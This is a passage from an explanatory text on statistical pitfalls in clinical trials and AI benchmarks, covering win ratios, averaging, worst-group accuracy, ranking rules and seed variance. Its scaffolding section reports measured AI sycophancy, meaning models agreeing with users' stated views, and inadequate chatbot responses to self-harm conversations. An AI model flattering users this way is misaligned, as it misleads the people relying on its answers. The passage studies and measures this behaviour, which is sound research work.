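### Ties, order and follow-up

When serious events are rare, the lowest tier can determine a trial's overall result. The TRILUMINATE trial tested a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. Wins minus losses came to +0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospital admission, and +14.4 for the lowest tier, a large improvement on a health questionnaire. The overall win ratio was 1.48, but the benefit came almost entirely from the questionnaire. Patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have affected their answers.

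DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin after a heart attack, had too few deaths and heart failure admissions for its original composite. While blind to which group did better, the researchers replaced it with seven tiers, the lowest being weight loss of at least 5%. The win ratio was 1.34 (interval 1.20 to 1.50), while the hazard ratio on the original composite was 0.95 (0.64 to 1.40). Weight loss contributed nearly 5 points, and the first four tiers contributed at most 0.3 points each. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the new analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

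Finely graded measures cause the opposite problem, because they leave few ties for the tiers below to break. In ATTRibute-CM, a trial in a rare heart disease, the researchers ranked a blood marker above walking distance, and the marker contributed 16.3 of the 27.8 points. The drug also improved walking distance, but this hardly affected the win ratio because few pairs were still tied by that tier. The order was partly a judgement, and the investigators changed the tiers twice during the trial.

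The length of follow-up can also change which patient wins. Suppose a treated patient is admitted to hospital in month 2, and researchers follow her for 12 months. An untreated patient is never admitted but dies in month 20. Over the 12 months they share, both are alive and only the treated patient has been admitted, so she loses. If researchers had followed her for three years and she had survived, she would have won. In longer trials, more pairs therefore tend to be decided by death and fewer by admission, even if the treatment works the same way.

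A win also counts the same whether one patient outlives the other by a day or by five years. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, also object that the ratio ignores ties. Among 1,000 pairs, 20 wins and 10 losses give a ratio of 2, and so do 600 wins and 300 losses. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio together with wins minus losses as a percentage of all pairs, which would be 1% in the first case and 30% in the second. That resolves the objection about ties, but it still doesn't show how large the difference was within each pair.

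With three or more treatments, pairwise comparisons can also go round in a circle, as majority votes can. Suppose each treatment has three patients, and we rank all nine from 1 (worst outcome) to 9 (best):

| Treatment | Patients' ranks | Compared with the next treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | Beats B in 5 of 9 pairs |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | Beats C in 5 of 9 pairs |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | Beats A in 5 of 9 pairs |

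The treatments form a cycle in which each has a win ratio of 1.25 against the next, so none is best. This can happen in a benchmark that compares several interventions, but not in a trial with two groups.

### Desirability of outcome ranking

*Desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR) also compares patients in pairs, but it first gives each patient a single level that summarizes everything that happened to them. Evans, Rubin and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, with a tiebreaker called RADAR. If two patients are on the same level, RADAR gives the higher rank to the one who took antibiotics for fewer days because, as *Beyond Accuracy* explains, "shorter is better" in managing antibiotic use.

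SHORTEN-2, a trial comparing 7 and 14 days of antibiotics for a bloodstream infection, uses both. Its plan, *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days of treatment*, defines the five levels below. The patient numbers are invented:

| Level | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cured without problems | 70 | 80 |
| 2. Cured, then relapsed | 10 | 5 |
| 3. Cured, with a severe side effect | 5 | 5 |
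| 4. Not cured | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Died | 10 | 7 |

Of the 10,000 pairs, the 7-day patient has a better outcome level in 1,635, a worse one in 2,605, and the same one in 5,760. The DOOR probability counts each tie as half a win, so a 7-day patient has about a 45% chance of the better outcome (16.35% + 28.8%). This is below 50%, so the shorter course is worse by this measure.

Now suppose RADAR breaks the ties, and every 7-day patient took antibiotics for fewer days than every 14-day patient. The 7-day patient then wins all 5,760 tied pairs, including those in which both patients died. The probability rises from 45% to 74%, so the shorter course looks much better despite three more deaths and ten fewer uncomplicated cures. The assumption may not hold for patients who relapse and need more antibiotics, but nearly all the ties are between patients who recovered without problems.

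*DOOR/RADAR: A Gateway Into the Unknown?* (2016) challenged the combined method within a year. The usual alternative is a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. They approve the shorter course only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. *Rethinking non-inferiority* describes the margin as "somewhat arbitrary", and DOOR/RADAR doesn't need one. But in the invented example, the shorter course would pass under DOOR/RADAR and fail a non-inferiority trial with a 10-point margin for uncomplicated cures, because the estimated loss is already 10 points.

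One answer to the criticism is to report the clinical ranking without the tiebreaker, as SHORTEN-2 plans to do in a secondary result. The tiebreaker also matters less when a trial isn't designed to compare treatments of different lengths. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* applied DOOR to a trial that added a second antibiotic to standard treatment. Patients on the combination had a 54.5% chance of a worse outcome than patients on standard treatment alone, and 55.3% after the researchers broke ties by the length of intravenous treatment. Both intervals included 50%.

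*The DOOR is open* (Hamasaki, He and Evans, 2023) describes a second analysis, called "partial credit", that takes account of how much worse one level is than another. Researchers score the worst level 0, the best 100 and the others in between, and can try several sets of scores. For the treatment that raised deaths from 5 to 8, suppose death scores 0, a hospital admission scores m and avoiding both scores 100. The treated average is 72 + 0.2m and the untreated average is 65 + 0.3m, so the treatment is better only if m is below 70, which means that preventing an admission is worth more than 30% of preventing a death. Most people would probably reject the treatment on that basis. Partial credit is a weighted average, so researchers must again choose an exchange rate between outcomes, but readers can see and dispute that choice.

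### Severity in AI safety benchmarks

Most AI safety benchmarks don't rank harms by severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A pass-or-fail rate that covers several kinds of harm has the same weakness as a composite endpoint. For example, HarmBench's overall attack success rate gives reproducing song lyrics the same weight as helping someone make a weapon.

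Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. For the model Claude 3 Haiku, their formula gives:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
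| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper prints figures equivalent to 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but the formula gives a higher figure for sexual content than for violence. Even the corrected figures are rough, because real requests may be milder than the benchmark's and an answer doesn't always cause harm. They also leave out severity, so they can't show whether 11 answers about self-harm are worse than 9,000 about sex.

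A trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health adds up severity scores. Experts assigned values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to four levels of need, so ten cases at the second level count as much as one at the top. As with the win ratio, enough mild cases can outweigh a severe one, but here experts chose how many that takes.

For conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the number of users, since the calculation assumes that 59% of teenagers use OpenAI's chatbot and 3% use Anthropic's, a ratio of about 20. Dividing 14 by 20 suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm per conversation was about 30% lower. The researchers present their estimates as illustrations, not counts of people harmed. A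 parent choosing a chatbot would need the figure per conversation, though a regulator deciding which company to inspect first might want the total.

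## Averaging over cases, tasks and models

Each outcome in a profile is usually itself an average. Accuracy is an average over questions, and researchers often average it again over tasks or models. At each step, increases in some cases can cancel decreases in others, so the result depends on which cases the average includes.

### Net change and total movement

Suppose researchers score the same n cases with and without an intervention, and the score on case i changes by δᵢ. The *net change* is the ordinary average:

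L = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

The *movement* is the average size of the changes, whatever their direction:

M = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n

If one case gains 0.20 and another loses 0.20, the mean change L is 0 and the mean absolute change M is 0.20. M is the sum of a part from gains, (M + L)/2, and a part from losses, (M − L)/2, which are both 0.10 here.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses this distinction to study *projectibility*, or whether a result on some cases justifies a conclusion about others. The data come from an experiment in which researchers put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions. Across 32 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the median net change in accuracy, ignoring its sign, was 0.0068, or less than one percentage point. Movement, the average size of the change in each question's score, had a median of 0.0678, or almost seven percentage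 points.

Reynolds warns against treating these 32 results as independent confirmations. They come from eight models, some of them related, that answered the same questions on four benchmarks. The results describe one dataset and don't establish how often benchmarks in general hide this much movement.

An intervention can have low movement and still be unsafe. In another of Reynolds's examples, ten of 100 cases have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after a change. Net change and movement are both zero, but the system still does badly on those ten cases. Someone deciding whether to use the system therefore needs to know how bad its worst cases are, as well as how much they changed.

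### Separating movement from noise

Chance errors partly cancel in the net change, but they add to the movement, which ignores signs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, and researchers ask it 20 times with an intervention and 20 times without. Even if the intervention does nothing, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

In their experiment with meaningless text, reported in *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated answers to estimate this noise. They asked each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after long strings of random letters. They then drew two sets of answers at random from those given without the added text and measured the movement between the sets. Any movement was noise, because both sets came from the same condition. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average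 from the movement they had observed.

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Subtracting the estimated noise of 2.1 points from the observed movement of 6.7 leaves 4.6. Reynolds's median of 6.78 points appears to use the uncorrected figures, and the median of the corrected ones is about 4.0. The correction tends to remove too much, because chance errors sometimes shrink a real change. The true movement in a typical comparison is therefore probably between 4 and 7 points, which is several times the net change.

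Noise also exaggerates the harm to the worst-affected questions. If researchers pick the tenth of questions with the largest measured falls, they will include some whose scores fell only by chance. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, scores on that tenth fell by 36.8 points. When Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to pick the questions and the other half to measure the fall, the fall was 29.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 38.1.

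Splitting the answers also showed that the changes on individual questions were mostly real. On MMLU-Pro, a model's changes in one half of its answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with its changes in the other half. The average correlation between different models was 0.00. Each model therefore had its own set of sensitive questions, so averaging over models would hide these changes, just as averaging over questions does.

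Some interventions mainly affect movement. The meaningless text left GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro unchanged but produced a corrected movement of 4.3 points. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step, the corrected movement fell to 1.3 points. A benchmark that recorded only the text's net effect would have missed this improvement. *StabilityBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep their answers under pressure, reports the share of answers that change in either direction alongside its measures of harm.

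### Safety scores under four configurations

Developers often run a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that adds steps such as planning or review. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models in four configurations:

- Direct: the model answers the question once.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first may revise it.
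- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

The models answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks in each configuration, which gave 62,808 answers. Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, but added one model and the sycophancy questions later. After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained. Most of the excluded answers were sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro that had come from an older Gemini model.

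This table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the refusal questions test whether they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

| Scaffold | All questions | Bias (BBQ) | TruthfulQA | Refusals | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −5.2 | +0.3 |
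| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −7.6 | +4.1 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.3 | −19.3 | +6.7 | +0.2 |

Over all questions, ReAct and multi-agent look the same, and both fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. But multi-agent did much worse on bias and better on TruthfulQA, while ReAct did worse on refusals. The overall figures also depend on how many questions each benchmark has. If each benchmark had equal weight, the changes would be −1.1 for ReAct, −0.5 for multi-agent and −5.2 for map-reduce.

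Map-reduce's effect on sycophancy looks negligible until the models are separated. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user's stated views:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
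| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The same scaffold made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less. The average size of the five changes is 8.9 points. Of 2,473 answer pairs, 336 changed for the better and 330 for the worse. Some of those changes may be noise, since each model answered each question only once per configuration, but the shifts for Opus and Llama are far too large to be due to chance.

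Part of map-reduce's harm on the other benchmarks arose because its separate steps rarely included the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, but Llama recovered none. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test. Without Opus, map-reduce's overall effect is −5.6 points, so the finding doesn't depend on that model.

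### What the variance shares show

Gringras also calculated how much of the variance in results each factor explained. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. A scaffold can matter and still explain little of the variance, because each result is a single safe or unsafe answer, and such results vary a great deal from question to question. A 7-point drop in one configuration out of four accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance, even though it means one more unsafe answer in every 14.

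The large share for benchmarks is also less informative than the 1.9% share for interactions between model and benchmark. The benchmarks clearly differ in difficulty, since models resisted sycophancy in 33.8% of direct answers and passed 90.8% of the bias questions. But an average would still rank the models correctly if every model found the same benchmarks hard. The interaction share is larger than the 1.5% for the model itself, so differences between models depend heavily on the benchmark.

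Some models ranked very differently on sycophancy and refusals. GPT-5.2 came second of five on sycophancy but last of six on refusals, where the published totals imply a score of about 55%. Llama 4 came last on sycophancy but second on refusals, with about 82%. The answer format also affected which model scored higher. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1% with multiple-choice answers, but Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0% when the models wrote their own.

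The study's first version made stronger claims. Its website, also titled *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), attributes 19.3% of the variance to the benchmark and 8.1% to the model, and describes the rankings as reversing completely. A forum post about that version, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, ranks Gemini last on sycophancy with 6.0%, but that score was based on answers from the wrong model.

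The post also estimated the reliability of a combined safety score, meaning the share of variance in models' average scores that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds, at 0.000. The revised estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models are too few to show whether a combined score is useless or quite good, so the study no longer supports the claim that such a score has no value. It does support testing the model and scaffold that a developer plans to use.

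### When the mix of cases reverses a comparison

An average can also mislead when the interventions face different cases. Charig, Webb and colleagues published a well-known example in the *British Medical Journal* in 1986. They compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer method that removes stones through a small puncture:

| Successful treatments | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
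| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than puncture for both small and large kidney stones, but less often overall. This reversal, which can appear when groups are combined, is called *Simpson's paradox*. It happened here because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open surgery cases but only 23% of the puncture cases.

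Statisticians remove the effect of the mix of stone sizes by applying each treatment's success rates to the same set of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, open surgery would succeed in 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or 83% of cases, and the puncture method in 78%, so the two overall figures swap. A patient who knows the size of the stone should use the figures for that size. However, the doctors didn't assign treatments at random, so the two groups of patients may still differ in other ways.

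The overall average is the right one for some purposes. It gives the share of each treatment's patients who recovered, which a hospital planning for repeat treatments would want to know. It also compares two interventions fairly when both face the same mix of cases, as in a large randomized trial or a benchmark where every model answers the same questions. An intervention that does better in every subgroup must then also do better overall.

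The overall figure is also the better guide when the intervention determines which group a case falls into. Under the map-reduce scaffold, the models sometimes mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions when splitting up a sycophancy question. Resistance to sycophancy fell by 6.2 points when they did and rose by 4.3 points when they didn't. A developer can't tell which group a question will fall into before running the scaffold, so the combined change for the chosen model is more useful for deciding whether to install it.

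Even in a benchmark, missing results can mean that models' averages cover different tasks. Gringras lists a direct safety rate of 89.6% for Gemini and 85.2% for Opus, but Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. On the three benchmarks that both models completed, Opus's rate works out at about 94%, higher than Gemini's 89.6%.

An overall figure can also mislead people whose own work has a different mix of tasks. Suppose a company's AI agents complete 50% of their research tasks overall, but 80% of those that involve monitoring training runs and 30% of those that involve writing server code. At those rates, a team whose work was four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth server code would see 70% success, while a team with the opposite mix would see 40%.

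Now suppose the overall rate was 25% six months earlier. A shift towards easier tasks could explain part of the rise. But if the lowest current rate for any type of task is 30%, no mix of tasks would give 25% at current rates, so the agents must have improved on at least some tasks.

### Weak groups inside a good average

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The face-classification program that Burnell and colleagues describe has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 65.5%, its accuracy for women with darker skin. Like a score that takes the lowest of several outcomes, worst-group accuracy doesn't let high accuracy in one group make up for low accuracy in another, and a very small group can determine the result.

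Half of the questions in the bias benchmark BBQ are ambiguous, and the unbiased response is that the passage doesn't give the answer. In the other half, the passage does give the answer. In a recent example, multi-agent review raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the others from 84.9% to 67.9%. Average accuracy fell by 7.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 17 points. In a related experiment, Gringras found that telling models to look hard for bias made them choose "unknown" more often, even when the passage contained the answer.

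Researchers can calculate worst-group accuracy only for groups they have labelled. *Hidden stratification* occurs when a category contains unlabelled groups on which a system performs very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The untreated patients were the ones who most needed a diagnosis.

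Burnell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program recognized ships and horses partly from backgrounds and watermarks. Besides calling for breakdowns of results, they suggest using statistical models to search for unanticipated features that affect performance. If developers publish the result for every case, other people can run these searches too.

### Small groups and false differences

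The worst group will look worse as researchers examine more groups. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of ten groups, and researchers test it on 50 questions per group. By chance alone, the lowest score will average about 71%. One remedy is to use half of the questions to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues did with repeated answers.

Researchers who test each group for a difference should also correct for the number of tests. Three common methods start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.) With m tests and a 5% limit:

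- Bonferroni's method accepts every p-value up to 0.05/m.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m, and accepts it and all the smaller ones.

If four groups give p-values of 0.004, 0.016, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni's method accepts one difference, Holm's two and Benjamini–Hochberg three. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted differences, under certain assumptions about how the tests are related. It suits a search for groups to investigate further, while Holm's method is better when a single false alarm would be a serious problem. Holm's method also accepts every difference that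 Bonferroni's does, so simplicity is usually the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

These corrections help decide which differences to believe, but they don't improve the estimates for small groups. *Partial pooling* does this by combining each group's score with the overall average:

estimate = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's score. Suppose the overall average is 80%, τ is 5 points and one group scores 60%. With 25 questions, s is about 8 points, so w is 0.28 and the estimate is 74%. With 400 questions, s is about 2 points, so w is 0.86 and the estimate is 63%.

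Partial pooling reduces the average error over many groups, but it can hide a real failure in a small one. If the true accuracy for the group with 25 questions is 60%, the estimate of 74% is 14 percentage points too high. Researchers should also publish the group's own score with its interval, and test more cases from any group where failure would be serious.

Combining groups completely is riskier still. Reynolds gives an invented example of a law firm that will use an AI research tool only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the final memos have serious defects. In ordinary use, one of 200 tested memos is defective, and the upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%. When the tool's search results include irrelevant cases, two of 200 are defective and the limit is 3.11%, so the firm can't yet approve the tool for those conditions. Combining the two sets would lower the limit to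 about 1.9%, but that figure would describe a mixture of conditions. The firm has to test more memos with poor search results to learn whether the tool is reliable under those conditions.

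## Turning scores into a ranking

Most people who read a leaderboard want to choose an entry, so they care more about the order than about the scores. Researchers often say that a benchmark puts entries in the wrong order, but they use different standards:

| The order conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|
| A later or larger test | A training method does best on small models but not on large ones |
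| The user's own priorities | The top model is accurate but too slow for the user |
| Dominance | An entry doesn't rank above another that it matches or beats on every task |
| A repeat of the same test | New questions or training runs put another entry first |

When two rules order the same scores differently, as they did for the mechanisms for AI agents, the better order depends only on the user's priorities. But when researchers use small experiments to choose training text for large models, they can check their choice by training the large models.

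### Six ranking rules

Three common rules use the scores themselves:

- The *mean* is the sum of the task scores divided by the number of tasks.
- The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the middle two.
- The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the scores, after dropping the lowest and highest quarters.

Three others use only the order of the entries on each task:

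- The *mean win rate* is the share of comparisons with other entries that an entry wins, averaged over tasks.
- The *Borda count* gives the last entry on each task 0 points, the next one up 1 point and so on, then adds up the points.
- The *Condorcet winner* is the entry that beats every other entry head to head, meaning on more tasks than it loses. Sometimes there isn't one.

Suppose three training methods each learn eight video games, with 0 for random play and 1 for human level:

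| Method | Scores from lowest to highest | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 14.2 | **2.00** | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.55** |

X has the highest mean because of one game. Y has the highest median although it learned nothing in three games. Z has the highest interquartile mean, but that figure would stay at 0.55 even if Z's two lowest scores fell to 0. The interquartile mean therefore conflicts with dominance, because it ties Z with a version that is worse on two games and better on none. The mean would always rank the better version higher. The interquartile mean is also a poor choice for a safety test, where the worst results may matter most.

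### A third entry changes the order

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks. On three of them the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Mean win rate | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 0.7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 2 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 3 to 2, but B has the higher mean win rate. Without C, A's mean win rate would be 0.6 and B's would be 0.4.

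The Borda count gives the same order as the mean win rate here, and it always does when no entries tie on a task. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of forecasting models, proves that with m entries

mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (m − 1)

B's average rank is 1.6, which gives 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

C is worse than B on every task, so nobody choosing among the three would pick it. But including C in the ranking puts B first, so B's developer could take the lead by submitting a slightly weaker copy of B.

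There is a case for putting B first, however. A comes last on two tasks, and B never does. C ranks between B and A on those tasks, which suggests that A may be well behind B, and the head-to-head count doesn't reflect this. But ranks are an unreliable measure of that gap because they depend on which other interventions were included, whereas the scores would show it directly.

### Arrow's theorem

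In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can avoid all such problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter. With at least three entries and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
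- **Social ordering:** it always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter always decides the result.

The mean win rate fails the independence condition, as the example with C shows. *Pairwise majority*, which puts A above B if more voters prefer A, meets that condition but can produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found one in the results of HELM, a set of public leaderboards, for the formal logic questions in MMLU:

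| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting across the three measures therefore gives no ranking, so users have to decide how much speed and length matter to them.

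The researchers searched for such cycles and found them in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. When they ranked models by average rank, they found 44 subjects in which adding one model reversed the order of two others. Such cases therefore exist in most subjects, but these counts don't measure how often they would occur in ordinary comparisons.

### Two ways around the theorem

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use comparable numerical scores. Suppose intervention A scores 80 on three tasks and 40 on two others, while B scores 78 on the first three and 70 on the other two. A's mean is 64 and B's is 74.8, so B ranks above A whatever a third intervention, C, scores. Ranking by the mean meets the benchmark versions of all five conditions because it uses the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking of the interventions on each task leaves out.

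This works only if a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, or if the builder has chosen weights that make them comparable. There is no natural way to convert between accuracy and seconds, for example. The scale also must not depend on the entries, so the builder can't rescale each task by its lowest and highest results.

The other way around the theorem is to give up universal domain, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Suppose a builder lines up the models from small to large and finds that each metric's score peaks at one model and falls with distance on either side. Speed might peak at the smallest model, accuracy at the largest and a third metric at one in between. Economists call such rankings *single-peaked*. If they are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle.

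Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three metrics, the result depended on what they measured:

| Metrics | Cases with a consistent ranking |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

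The consistent ranking in the middle row is less reassuring than it looks because efficiency hardly affects it. The accuracy measures are almost identical, differing mainly in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so two of them will usually outvote the efficiency measure. In a separate test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine-learning repository, only 40 gave a consistent ranking, though 21 more had a single model that beat all the others.

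The researchers also redrew the questions at random from the existing ones to check whether rankings by accuracy, time and length would hold if the test were repeated. Where the original ranking was consistent, the same model ranked first in 87.1% of redraws, and the full order stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Repeating the test in reinforcement learning

Repeating runs is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores, and doing more runs takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how far published comparisons depended on chance variation between a few runs.

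Agarwal and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark on which programs learn 26 video games from two to three hours of play each. In most earlier papers, researchers had trained each algorithm three or five times per game, averaged its scores on each game, and reported the median of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small random sets of runs to see which medians researchers might have reported from only a few runs.

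The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were probably wrong. Papers reported a higher median for the algorithm OTR than for another, DER, but the larger set of runs suggests that DER may be better. Researchers using the median would need about 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

The expected median also changed with the number of runs. For an algorithm called SPR, it differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is over a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. The size and direction of this bias vary between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare them.

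One error came from inconsistent scoring rather than chance. CURL had seemed better than DER, but its developers had reported the highest score reached during training, while most others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues measured both algorithms at the end of training, the results strongly favoured DER.

They recommend three changes:

- Report an interval around each overall score. To calculate it, researchers redraw the runs for each game at random, recalculate the score and repeat this many times.
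- Use the interquartile mean of all runs on all games, which varied much less than the median.
- Plot the share of runs that score above each possible level. If one algorithm's curve is higher throughout, it is better at every level.

Intervals changed the conclusions on other benchmarks too. On a longer Atari test with 55 games, the algorithm M-IQN had a higher reported median than the older Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. On a set of robot control tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones their developers said they beat.

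The algorithms in the longer Atari test also ranked differently under the median and the interquartile mean. More runs wouldn't remove that difference, because the two statistics measure different things. The mean can be more misleading than either. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times human level on one game, James Bond. Averaged over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, while human-level play on every game would give a mean of 1.

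Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often a run of a newer algorithm would beat a run of an older one on a randomly chosen game from the Procgen benchmark. For several claimed improvements the chance was only 50–70%, and for one it was 40–50%. A real improvement can still produce a figure near 60%. If scores follow a bell curve and the newer algorithm raises them by a third of a standard deviation on every game, it will beat the older one about 59% of the time.

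### Current practice in reinforcement learning

Some researchers now follow this advice. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten seeds and expresses the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the average score. This percentage fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped so much that the order of the methods was unclear. Even with ten seeds, the percentage was about 30% on the hardest tasks.

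Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, the sample-size formula used earlier gives 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain between two training methods, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. Many published gains are around 2 points, but almost no researchers run that many seeds.

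*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, withdraws a conclusion from an earlier draft, which had treated a score of 0 out of 14 from a single run as a limit of the method. Repeating the training with five seeds gave success rates from 0 to 86%.

### Voting rules on language benchmarks

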